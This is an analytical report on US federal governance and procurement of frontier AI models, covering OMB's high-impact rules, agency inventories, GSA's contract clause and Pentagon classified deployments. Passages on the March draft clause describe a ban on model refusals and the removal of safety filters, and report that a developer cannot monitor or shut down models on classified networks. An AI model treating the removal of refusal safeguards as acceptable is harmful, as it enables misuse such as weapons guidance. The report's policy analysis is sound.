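OMB's high-impact test applies to each use of a model, so the same frontier model can have some uses that are high-impact and others that are not. If staff use a chatbot to summarise their email and decide which messages to open, the use is not high-impact, because it isn't on OMB's list and nobody's benefits or liberty depend on the result. If managers relied on those summaries to decide whom to discipline, the use would fall under the list's federal employment category. What is being summarised can also matter. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) counts "Summarization of Clinical Data" among its high-impact uses, according to GovExec's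 *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to read each disability claimant's medical file and recommend whether to grant the claim, while an official makes the final decision. Benefit decisions are on OMB's list, and the claimant's income depends on the outcome. The only open question is whether the recommendation is "a principal basis" for the decision.

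There is a good case that the model's answer is a principal basis for the decision. The official starts from it, and the word "a" allows a decision to have several principal bases. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But it accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without its output being a principal basis. The agency could reply that its official reads the whole file and reaches her own conclusion.

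The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the civil service, made nearly the same argument about job applications in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes its memo, which covers AI that summarises applicants' records and makes recommendations about them. Although hiring is also on OMB's list, OPM advised that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. In OPM's view, that review gives the decision its "own justification". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that such a recommendation would strongly influence who gets the job.

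OPM's reasoning depends on officials doing the independent review. An official with a long queue of claims and a recommendation at the top of each file may not do it, even if the agency's manual requires it. A high rate of agreement with the model would not show that officials are reviewing claims independently, because they could agree either because the model is accurate or because they are inattentive. The agency could insert some wrong recommendations and count how many the officials catch, but OMB does not require any such check before an agency rebuts the presumption. Without that evidence, a recommendation to grant or deny is more naturally read as a principal basis for the decision.

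Agencies have classified similar uses differently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection marked such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classified it as high-impact.

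### What a high-impact use requires

If the benefits agency accepts that its disability model is high-impact, it has to follow seven minimum practices:

- *Testing before deployment.* The agency could run the model on old claims and compare the results with the final decisions. If the vendor will not share the model's internals, the agency can query the service and study the answers.
- *An impact assessment.* This covers the expected benefit compared with the current process, the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
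- *Monitoring.* Staff look for errors and for changes in the system after deployment, such as a vendor's update that makes the model stricter about back pain.
- *Training.* Officials learn how to interpret the model's output and manage its risks.
- *Human oversight.* The agency also needs a fail-safe where practicable.
- *Review and appeal.* Claimants must have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal. The agency can use its existing appeals process.
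- *Feedback.* The agency gives users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

M-25-21 does not give the claimant a right to know that a model was used in the decision. She can appeal a denial, but she would be unlikely to know to argue that the model had misread her scan results.

A pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in or out.

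Outside a pilot, an agency needs a waiver to skip a required practice. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, after a written risk assessment of the particular system. The officer must find either that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or that it would unacceptably impede critical operations, a ground that Biden's national security framework also allowed. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and publish a summary.

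If a high-impact use does not comply and has no waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function, though it can keep the rest of the software running. OMB can demand records and review an agency's compliance. Like the President's memoranda, M-25-21 does not give a claimant the right to sue to have the model switched off.

### What changed from M-24-10

Vought kept M-24-10's governance boards, compliance plans, impact assessments and requirement to stop non-compliant uses, as well as its officers, inventories and testing. The main differences are in how agencies classify their uses of AI and what they must do for the people affected.

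| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Two: "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One: "high-impact" |
| Rebutting the presumption | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An appropriate official, with written notice to the chief AI officer; OMB sees it on request |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between demographic groups; stop if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | Describe effects on civil rights, and planned remedies, in the impact assessment |
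| Notice | Tell people when AI use leads to a decision against them | No such duty |
| Opting out | Offer a human alternative, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Pilots | No general exemption in real-world conditions | Exempt, on conditions |

Vought also dropped an instruction not to use AI if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks, and added a requirement that an official sign to accept the risk. Brookings noted in 2025 that the list of uses presumed to be high-impact no longer includes election infrastructure or replicating a person's likeness without consent.

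Some commentators have overstated the changes to waivers. The two memoranda word the test for granting one identically, although Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, describes it as more permissive than before. M-24-10 already required a public summary of each waiver, but Brookings presented public disclosure as new in its 2025 comparison.

The phrase "principal basis" also predates the Trump administration, since agencies had to apply it under M-24-10. The more important change is that the presumption, which under M-24-10 covered AI used for any listed purpose, now covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category. This is circular, because the official is supposed to determine whether the AI serves as a principal basis, and it lets an agency argue that the presumption never arose.

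Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found signs of both continuity and loosening. Agencies classified 175 (about 85%) of the uses they had earlier marked as rights- or safety-impacting as high-impact under the new rules. They downgraded another 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of those cases, they said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. They upgraded eight other uses to high-impact.

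### The inventories in numbers

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, by GovExec's count, up from 710 in 2023. GovExec puts the growth since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69%. The rates differ because the government first gave the 2024 total as about 1,700 and later raised it to 2,133, according to FedScoop. Brookings's rate uses the later, more complete total.

Even 69% exaggerates the growth in actual use. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began reporting research projects it had previously left out, according to a spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%. The total also includes uses that had already ended (roughly 9%). Among the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or not yet in service.

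Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, they had marked 351 as rights- or safety-impacting, or 16.5%. The percentage fell partly because of NASA's research projects. The VA reported 215 of the 445, nearly half. The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest inventory, with 447 uses, but marked very few as high-impact. Agencies separately listed 110 uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but that they determined are not.

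The best official figures on generative AI stop at 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 282 of 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies that year were generative, or about 25%. In 2023, the figure was 32 of 571, or 6%. A 2025 percentage would be hard to interpret because agencies no longer have to report common uses of commercial chatbots one by one.

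Waivers are very rare in the published inventories. One of the few is for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the tool's independent review, even though the department classifies it as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. The Labor Department said in its compliance plan that it did not expect to grant any waivers, as Langevin notes. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

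The small number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies follow all the practices, because an agency that finds the practices burdensome can avoid them more easily by deciding that the use is not high-impact than by seeking a waiver. That decision takes a written explanation from one official, whereas a waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certification every year.

### What agencies can leave out

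Agencies can report many uses of off-the-shelf software collectively. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists twenty of them, including sorting email, summarising long reports, drafting documents, writing code, transcribing meetings and searching agency information. An agency only has to certify that such a use exists, and can report it once even if several offices have it. It can leave out the details required for an individual entry, such as the problem the AI is meant to solve, the data behind it and whether it involves personal information. OMB allows this because it considers separate entries for every commercial tool "impracticable".

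This makes sense for unlocking a phone by face recognition, which is also on the list. It works less well for frontier models, because much of what staff do with a general-purpose chatbot falls under the same twenty headings. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. All of that use can appear in the inventory as a few lines about drafting and summarising.

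As an exception, agencies must always report high-impact uses individually. If a benefits agency used an ordinary chatbot to recommend decisions on disability claims, it could not simply list this use under "summarizing". But the rule works only if someone at the agency recognises that staff are using the chatbot this way.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to file these inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies may also withhold a use from the public version if disclosure law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment or conceal inefficiency. Some published entries contain little detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text".

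### Compliance since 3 April 2026

Agencies had 365 days from the date of M-25-21 to document that their high-impact uses followed the minimum practices. That made the deadline 3 April 2026, the date OMB also gave in its reporting guidance. Brookings' 2025 article gives 15 April, apparently counting from the day OMB released the memorandum.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The VA had filled in the risk-management entries for 90 high-impact uses in service and had retired four others or moved them back to development, where the practices do not yet apply. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply, and its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

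Some claims of compliance did not match the inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed no completed independent review and showed that monitoring was still in development. The State Department had two high-impact uses left after retiring a third and gave no information about an appeals process for either.

The Energy Department decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were no longer high-impact, which exempted them from the practices required for high-impact uses. This may well have been right for a general office assistant. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system, and the agency's one remaining high-impact use in service did not yet meet all the requirements.

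The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updates nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity by biometric matching.

Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in service across the government lacked some of the required risk information. That figure includes cases where agencies described safeguards as still in progress. Agencies may have run tests without reporting them, and late updates may have lowered the figure since Brookings published it in mid-April.

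Nearly six months after the deadline, the Small Business Administration still had no process for identifying high-impact uses, and its AI board had not met. Its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, reported this in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency's inventory also omitted a pilot it was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans. A pilot can be exempt from the minimum practices, but it still belongs in the inventory. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

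### Self-classification and the case for speed

Critics mostly object to how much agencies decide for themselves. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the 2026 Brookings report, called the principal-basis test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is easier to apply and would clearly cover the disability model, but it could also cover a spell-checker that an official uses to write the decision, unless OMB added a threshold.

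Langevin is more concerned that agencies that design their own procedures will do so unevenly, and that small ones may lack the staff to do it properly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that OMB's guidance does not fully address the major privacy risks.

OMB argues that a lighter process helps agencies serve the public better by letting them adopt useful tools quickly. In M-25-21, Vought told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and keep precautions proportionate to the risk. Ueland said he was relieved that the government could use new technology as it came onto the market, since slow purchasing and security reviews have often left agencies with outdated tools. There is also some evidence that agencies have been too cautious. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that they were too often treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

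The inventories cannot show whether lighter rules speed up adoption. Reported uses tripled between 2023 and 2024, under Biden, but his minimum practices did not take effect until December 2024. Vought replaced them four months later and gave agencies a year to meet the new ones. Nearly all the growth in the inventories therefore came when neither set was binding. Brookings' interviews and data point to other obstacles, including a shortage of AI specialists, budgets that agencies must plan a year and a half ahead, and security approvals designed for software that rarely changes.

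Agencies could also publish more without delaying their AI tools. An agency that has finished an impact assessment, for example, could post it after removing private and security-sensitive details. For most of the minimum practices, agencies report on the inventory form only whether they have done the work, not what they found. Friedler noted that the VA published less in 2025 than in 2024 about how it protects veterans from inappropriate uses.

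## How civilian agencies buy frontier models, and on what terms

A civilian agency can usually order a chatbot for its staff under a contract that GSA has already negotiated. The main one is the Multiple Award Schedule, which MeriTalk describes as a long-term, government-wide contract for buying commercial products and services from pre-approved vendors. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule on 5 August 2025 (GSA, 2025), and within weeks agencies could get each for a dollar or less. Security approvals and contract terms have been harder to settle than price.

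### From a need to a working account

GSA's buying page advises agencies to define the problem before looking at products, start with a small group of users, and check whether software they already pay for includes a suitable model. If none does, the agency can place an order on the schedule, often through a reseller.

The assistant then needs two kinds of security approval. The first comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), under which assessors check a cloud service against a common set of security controls so that each agency does not have to repeat the work. GSA allows purchases from providers still going through this process. The second is the agency's own authority to operate, in which a senior official accepts the risk of running a particular system with the agency's data. A FedRAMP assessor can establish that the developer encrypts stored conversations,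 but not whether the agency has connected the assistant to personnel files that most staff should not see. GSA recommends building on another agency's authority to operate where one exists.

FedRAMP approval is often slow. In 2025, according to FedScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the delay by offering their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while they waited for their own accreditation. An agency that already had an account with one of those platforms could start sooner, though this also made the cloud companies part of the supply chain. Anthropic's government version of Claude now supports work at FedRAMP's "High" level, for sensitive but unclassified data.

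Agencies that only want to compare models can use USAi, a shared platform that GSA launched in August 2025 for testing and adopting AI tools. It was free for about a year. In September 2026, GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of usage, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how much the fee is.

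### From a dollar to a meter

The low prices came from OneGov, a programme GSA started in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies as if the government were one customer. On 6 August, GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced Claude at $1 for all three branches of government. Google then undercut both with Gemini at $0.47, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*.

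| Product | Opening offer, August 2025 | Offer in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% discount on tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% discount on tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| USAi | Free | Platform fee plus usage costs |

GSA also lists xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency and the search company Perplexity's product at $0.25, both until March 2027. Claude is on the list despite the February 2026 order for agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

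Developers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. When the price was $1 per agency, heavier use did not raise the bill. With metered pricing, an agency that doubles its use roughly doubles its bill, and a long document costs more to summarise than a short one. GSA warns that costs "can grow quickly" and recommends setting usage limits.

Metering suits an agency with a few occasional users. GSA's agreement with OpenAI has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment, so an agency pays nothing when it isn't using ChatGPT. The price is 50% off OpenAI's standard rates, so it would rise if those rates did. GSA describes the pricing as "stable" but did not say whether OpenAI may raise its standard rates before the end of 2028.

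### What the savings figures measure

GSA puts OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from the AI agreements. It says those agreements expanded access to AI for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. GSA published these figures without explaining how it calculated them.

The AI savings work out at $400 per employee with access. The amount saved depends on what the agency would otherwise have paid, and the most generous method would assume that it would have bought everyone a licence at the commercial price. Suppose an agency pays $1 in total for 10,000 employees to use a tool that normally costs $400 each. By that method, it saves $4 million. If it would otherwise have bought only 500 licences, it saves $200,000, and the other 9,500 employees gain a tool that the agency did not consider worth buying for them. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing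 arm, attributed OneGov's savings to combined purchasing and less duplication, which is a different explanation from a temporary discount.

The 3.5 million figure also counts everyone with access to AI, whether or not they use it. It is close to the combined size of the federal civilian workforce and the active-duty military, so it probably includes everyone whose agency has placed an order. In May 2026, GSA official Birgit Smeltzer said that just over 120 orders had made AI available to about 3.4 million people. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over a million users, but that count included users in state and local governments.

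### Do low opening prices create dependence?

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, defended the offers as a way for agencies with little AI experience to experiment on low-risk tasks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says*. The offers let an agency find out whether a tool is any good before it has to justify a large budget.

In a March 2026 paper discussed in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the real costs of promotional deals come later. Staff build up projects, saved instructions and habits around a product, so by the time the promotion ends the agency cannot easily give it up. She calls this behavioural lock-in, because it can happen even when nothing technical prevents a switch. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's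 main purchasing rulebook, already warns officials about vendors that bid below cost in the hope of recovering the money afterwards. She thinks agencies should have secured the terms they wanted during the promotional period, when they could still walk away.

The first renewals give her argument some support. In August 2026, with the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers due to expire on 30 September, GSA had no public plan for replacing them. Google's reseller was telling customers that they would have to renew at a per-user price. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had expected vendors to propose renewal prices based on each agency's recorded usage. That would make prices more transparent, but vendors could also see from the same records which agencies would find it hardest to leave.

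Agencies did better than Tillipman feared. They got long discounts on ChatGPT and Claude without committing to any spending, and Google kept its nominal price for at least another five months. Until at least February 2027, an agency that finds ChatGPT too expensive can move its staff to Gemini for less than a dollar. With several vendors competing, agencies look more likely to become dependent on chatbots in general than on a particular one. They would still be in a weak position if all the vendors raised their prices at about the same time. Taking the tools away would not necessarily end their use, either. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

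GSA has not published how many agencies switched products or stopped buying after September, or how much the rest now pay. Those figures would be better evidence.

### OMB's buying rules

OMB had tried to anticipate lock-in. On the day Vought signed M-25-21, he also signed its companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It covers civilian purchases but excludes national security systems and AI features in common commercial products such as word processors.

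Vought told agencies to seek competition and to write contracts that let them leave a vendor, with terms on moving their data elsewhere and on transparent pricing. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models unless the agency explicitly consents. Agencies should also use AI developed and produced in the United States as much as possible, but this preference does not ban foreign products.

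These terms address technical lock-in better than behavioural lock-in. An agency that can export its conversations and documents in a standard format can load them into a rival product. But instructions that staff have refined over a year for one model may work badly on another, and a standard file format doesn't fix that. M-25-22 leaves each agency to write its own contract language. Clause 552.239-7001 of GSA's acquisition regulation is the most ambitious attempt so far to turn the policy into standard terms. The law firm Bradley (2026) expects other agencies to follow, since M-25-22 directs all of them to adopt similar requirements.

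### Political bias as a contract term

The clause also carries out Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which made bias a financial risk for vendors. The order required agencies to write contracts that charge the vendor for decommissioning a model if the agency terminates because the vendor hasn't complied after a reasonable time to fix the problem.

OMB's December 2025 guidance, M-26-04, requires agencies to obtain documentation about a model and how its developer tests it, and to revise their purchasing policies accordingly. OMB also described compliance as "material to contract eligibility and payment". The law firm Baker Botts thinks OMB chose that phrase to invoke the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment.

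Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a language model is ideologically neutral. Baker Botts pointed out that officials could treat a company's tests for racial or sexual bias as ideological, even though some state laws increasingly expect such tests. The first draft of GSA's clause increased that risk by naming "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of "ideological dogmas". GSA removed the example in June and cut most of the "unbiased AI principles" from the final version.

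*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) notes that contractors must still document, on request, how they test for compliance with the principles, even though the clause no longer lists them. Contractors presumably have to look them up in Trump's order. The government may also still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said could mean different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still use the clause to put political pressure on vendors, but have less opportunity than under the drafts.

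### The March and June drafts

GSA published the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, the same week the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. It barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it overrode any conflicting commercial terms.

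Suppose a developer's usage policy prohibits using its model to monitor people's social media accounts. Under the draft, an agency with legal authority for such monitoring could have used the model for it anyway, and the developer would have had to remove any filter or hidden instructions that blocked this use. The developer could have kept refusals that the model learned in training, because the draft did not require developers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers often combine these methods, so this distinction would have been hard to apply.

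The 17 June revision was narrower. Except for the first row, the comparison below draws mainly on Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

| Subject | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | No refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | No such ban among the licence terms that Venable lists |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
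| Scope | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term left undefined | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or where their role is incidental |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors "maximize" use of models from US-incorporated companies free of foreign control; incidental foreign components allowed |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor responsible for anyone who directly or indirectly provides the AI | Separate duties for four roles: developer, operator, integrator and service provider |
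| Termination over bias | Contractor pays decommissioning costs, with no right to a warning | Costs only after specific written notice and a failure to fix the problem |
| Trade secrets | No express protection | No duty to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets |

The law firm Venable, in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, considered the new licence much improved but advised vendors to watch the scope of each order. Under the June wording, disputes over permitted uses would move from the clause to the order. An order for "summarising public comments on proposed rules" would give the agency very little room, while an order for "AI services in support of the department's mission" could again allow use for nearly any lawful purpose.

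The March draft took its definition of American AI from OMB's M-25-22 but prohibited foreign AI, whereas the memo only stated a preference for American AI. The June draft returned to a preference and focused on control, such as whether a foreign government could force a company to hand over federal data.

The warning before termination was a correction too. Trump's order had called for time to fix problems, and the March draft left it out.

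### Industry's objections

The first complaints about GSA's AI clause concerned procedure. GSA posted the March draft on a page for schedule contractors, with 14 days for comments, instead of following the usual rulemaking process. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* noted the short deadline, and Baker Botts suggested that the deadline was open to legal challenge, because a statute requires 60 days for purchasing policies with significant effects outside the agency. GSA then extended the deadline to 3 April and delayed adding the clause to the schedule, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. It published the June draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with 47 days for comments and a public listening session.

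The most detailed objections to the March text are in the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. The Coalition, an association of companies that sell through GSA, argued that:

- a ban on foreign components would exclude products with any open-source parts of uncertain origin
- a ban on refusals could cover the safeguards that stop a model from explaining how to build weapons
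- "eyes off" rules, which limited human access to government data to what was strictly necessary, would make it hard for support staff to investigate a user's problem
- the government would own nearly everything a system produced, including logs and routine software actions.

The objection about foreign components is persuasive, since a company cannot trace the nationality of everyone who contributed to an open-source library. The objection about refusals is partly right. The draft exempted retraining, so a model would have kept any tendency to refuse that it learned in training, but the draft had no exception for safety filters. Baker Botts went further and argued that a company might be unable to comply with both the clause and the EU's AI Act, which requires safeguards on high-risk systems. That seems overstated, because a safeguard required by law is hard to describe as a discretionary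 policy.

By August, the debate had shifted to the duties of companies further up the supply chain. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but called the June duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, so a developer may not know that a federal contractor is using its model. The council also asked for a phased timetable (PSC, 2026). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote to GSA that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Palantir also had major objections, and that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

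### The final clause

GSA adopted Nvidia's principle. As Will reported, the final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. It covers AI that the government buys, including document and productivity tools with a language model as a material feature, but generally not tools that contractors use internally. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

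The clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service, including click-through terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA also made the suspension term less favourable to vendors. In June, it could suspend a model only until the vendor had dealt with the problem, but now it can do so at any time.

Tillipman influenced the definition of protected data. GSA added "government usage context", which covers records that together reveal how the government works, even if no single record does. For example, logs showing that a competition regulator's staff asked a model 4,000 questions about one airline in a week could reveal an investigation, even if the logs contained no confidential documents. The definition makes it harder for a vendor to argue that such logs are just technical data.

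Since 19 October, contracting officers have had to put the clause in new GSA contracts, and they may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to add it to the schedule in an update on 6 November. Replacing this class deviation with a formal regulation will require another round of public comment, which GSA has not scheduled.

### A small reseller's problem

Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The tool uses a large developer's model and sends each document to that developer's servers, under standard terms that the company accepted with a click and cannot negotiate.

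Under the March draft, this company would have been responsible for the developer's compliance with the entire clause. It would have had to guarantee that the model contained no foreign components, that the developer logged every employee's access to VA documents, and that the model did not refuse requests on policy grounds. The company could not check most of this from outside. It could ask the developer for a special contract, but a developer with millions of customers has little reason to negotiate with a customer that spends a few thousand dollars a month.

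The company could then give up the sale, or certify compliance and risk a lawsuit under the Act. As Baker Botts explains, every invoice could count as a separate false claim, and any employee who knew of a problem could bring a case on the government's behalf. Whistleblowers and other private parties filed 1,297 new cases under the Act in the 2025 fiscal year. However, the Supreme Court has held that a violation must really matter to the government's decision to pay, and that calling a requirement "material" does not settle the question. If the VA knew about the gap and went on paying, the company would have a good defence. The case would also depend on what the company actually believed when it sent the invoice.

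The June draft required less of the company but still depended on the developer's cooperation. The company had to identify which of the four roles the developer filled, possibly more than one. It then had to either include the matching terms in its contract with the developer or obtain a statement that the developer had implemented them. It also had to report any known violation within 72 hours.

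The final clause requires "best efforts" in choosing and overseeing subcontractors, a more realistic standard for a small firm. The company can demonstrate those efforts with records of its checks and written statements from the developer. On a $400,000 order, the cap would also limit the company's decommissioning costs to $100,000. But because the developer's servers process VA documents, the company still has to pass the clause on to the developer, and the clause gives the company no more bargaining power. The cap does not apply to damages under the False Claims Act.

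One option is for the company to use a developer that has already accepted GSA's terms. OpenAI, a large developer, accepted some version of the clause in its OneGov agreement. But that agreement covers OpenAI's sales to governments, so OpenAI would still need to extend the same terms to the company's account.

The company could also run an open-weight model on its own machines. The developer would then never receive VA documents, and there would be nothing to pass on. But the company would take over the security work that the developer used to do. It would also have to check the model for foreign control, because GSA relaxed that requirement only for models whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights.

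## Frontier models in the military and intelligence agencies

The Pentagon buys models from the same few companies as the civilian agencies, but it keeps classified information on networks that those companies' ordinary services cannot reach. More than half of its workforce of about three million have used GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial chatbots for unclassified work. Intelligence analysts and operational planners also use models on those classified networks, but much less is public about this use.

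### From a contract to a chat window

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). CDAO was already offering models through an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage's software and through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military data.

Staff may not put controlled information into the public version of a chatbot, so the company and the Pentagon have to set up a separate copy of the model on approved servers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) grades cloud services by Impact Level, which reflects how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss or corruption would do. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets out four levels.

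| Level | Data | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information that needs no special control | The cloud company's own internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | A gateway that the Pentagon monitors |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | A gateway that the Pentagon monitors |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | None outside the secret network |

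The guide does not cover anything classified above secret. Officials use "IL7" for the most highly classified systems, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls this a "semi-official term".

DISA first grants the cloud service a provisional authorisation for a particular level. The programme manager who wants to use the service then needs an authority to operate, as in a civilian agency. Both steps assess security, so a model that passes them can still give wrong answers. The requirements also normally give the Pentagon the only keys to its encrypted data. This helps it leave a vendor, because it can make the data unreadable by destroying the keys, without the vendor's cooperation.

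ChatGPT took more than six months to get through this process. Work on a version for controlled information began in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). OpenAI expected to launch it in early July, but it did not reach GenAI.mil until 31 August. A former defence official called such preparation "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, track users' different security conditions, and anticipate what people will ask. While DISA builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

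Connecting a model to existing military software takes more work than providing a chatbot on a web page, and it gives the model access to more data. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that the classified version of Claude sat "on top" of other software and appeared only in certain places. She said it could summarise the information there but was not connected to anything that could act in the physical world, such as a weapon.

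### What changes on a classified network

A cloud service at IL6 runs on dedicated equipment in a building approved for classified work. It connects only to SIPRNet, the military's secret network, and shares no hardware with customers outside the federal government, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. A model there cannot search the web, so it can answer an analyst's question about this morning's news only if someone has already brought that news onto the network.

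Updates are also slower because a replacement model needs security reviews and approvals. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was "simple", but Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

How much a company can see of its model's use depends on the deployment. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could not monitor, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them on classified systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If so, Anthropic already lacks the power that Trump's no-disable rule is meant to take away, and it cannot directly see when users break its usage policy or when the model starts making a new kind of mistake.

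OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement. The company's models run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, its own safety software stays in operation, and OpenAI employees with security clearances remain involved. This gives the company a better chance of catching misuse and faults. It may also let the company block requests, which is harder to reconcile with the no-disable rule.

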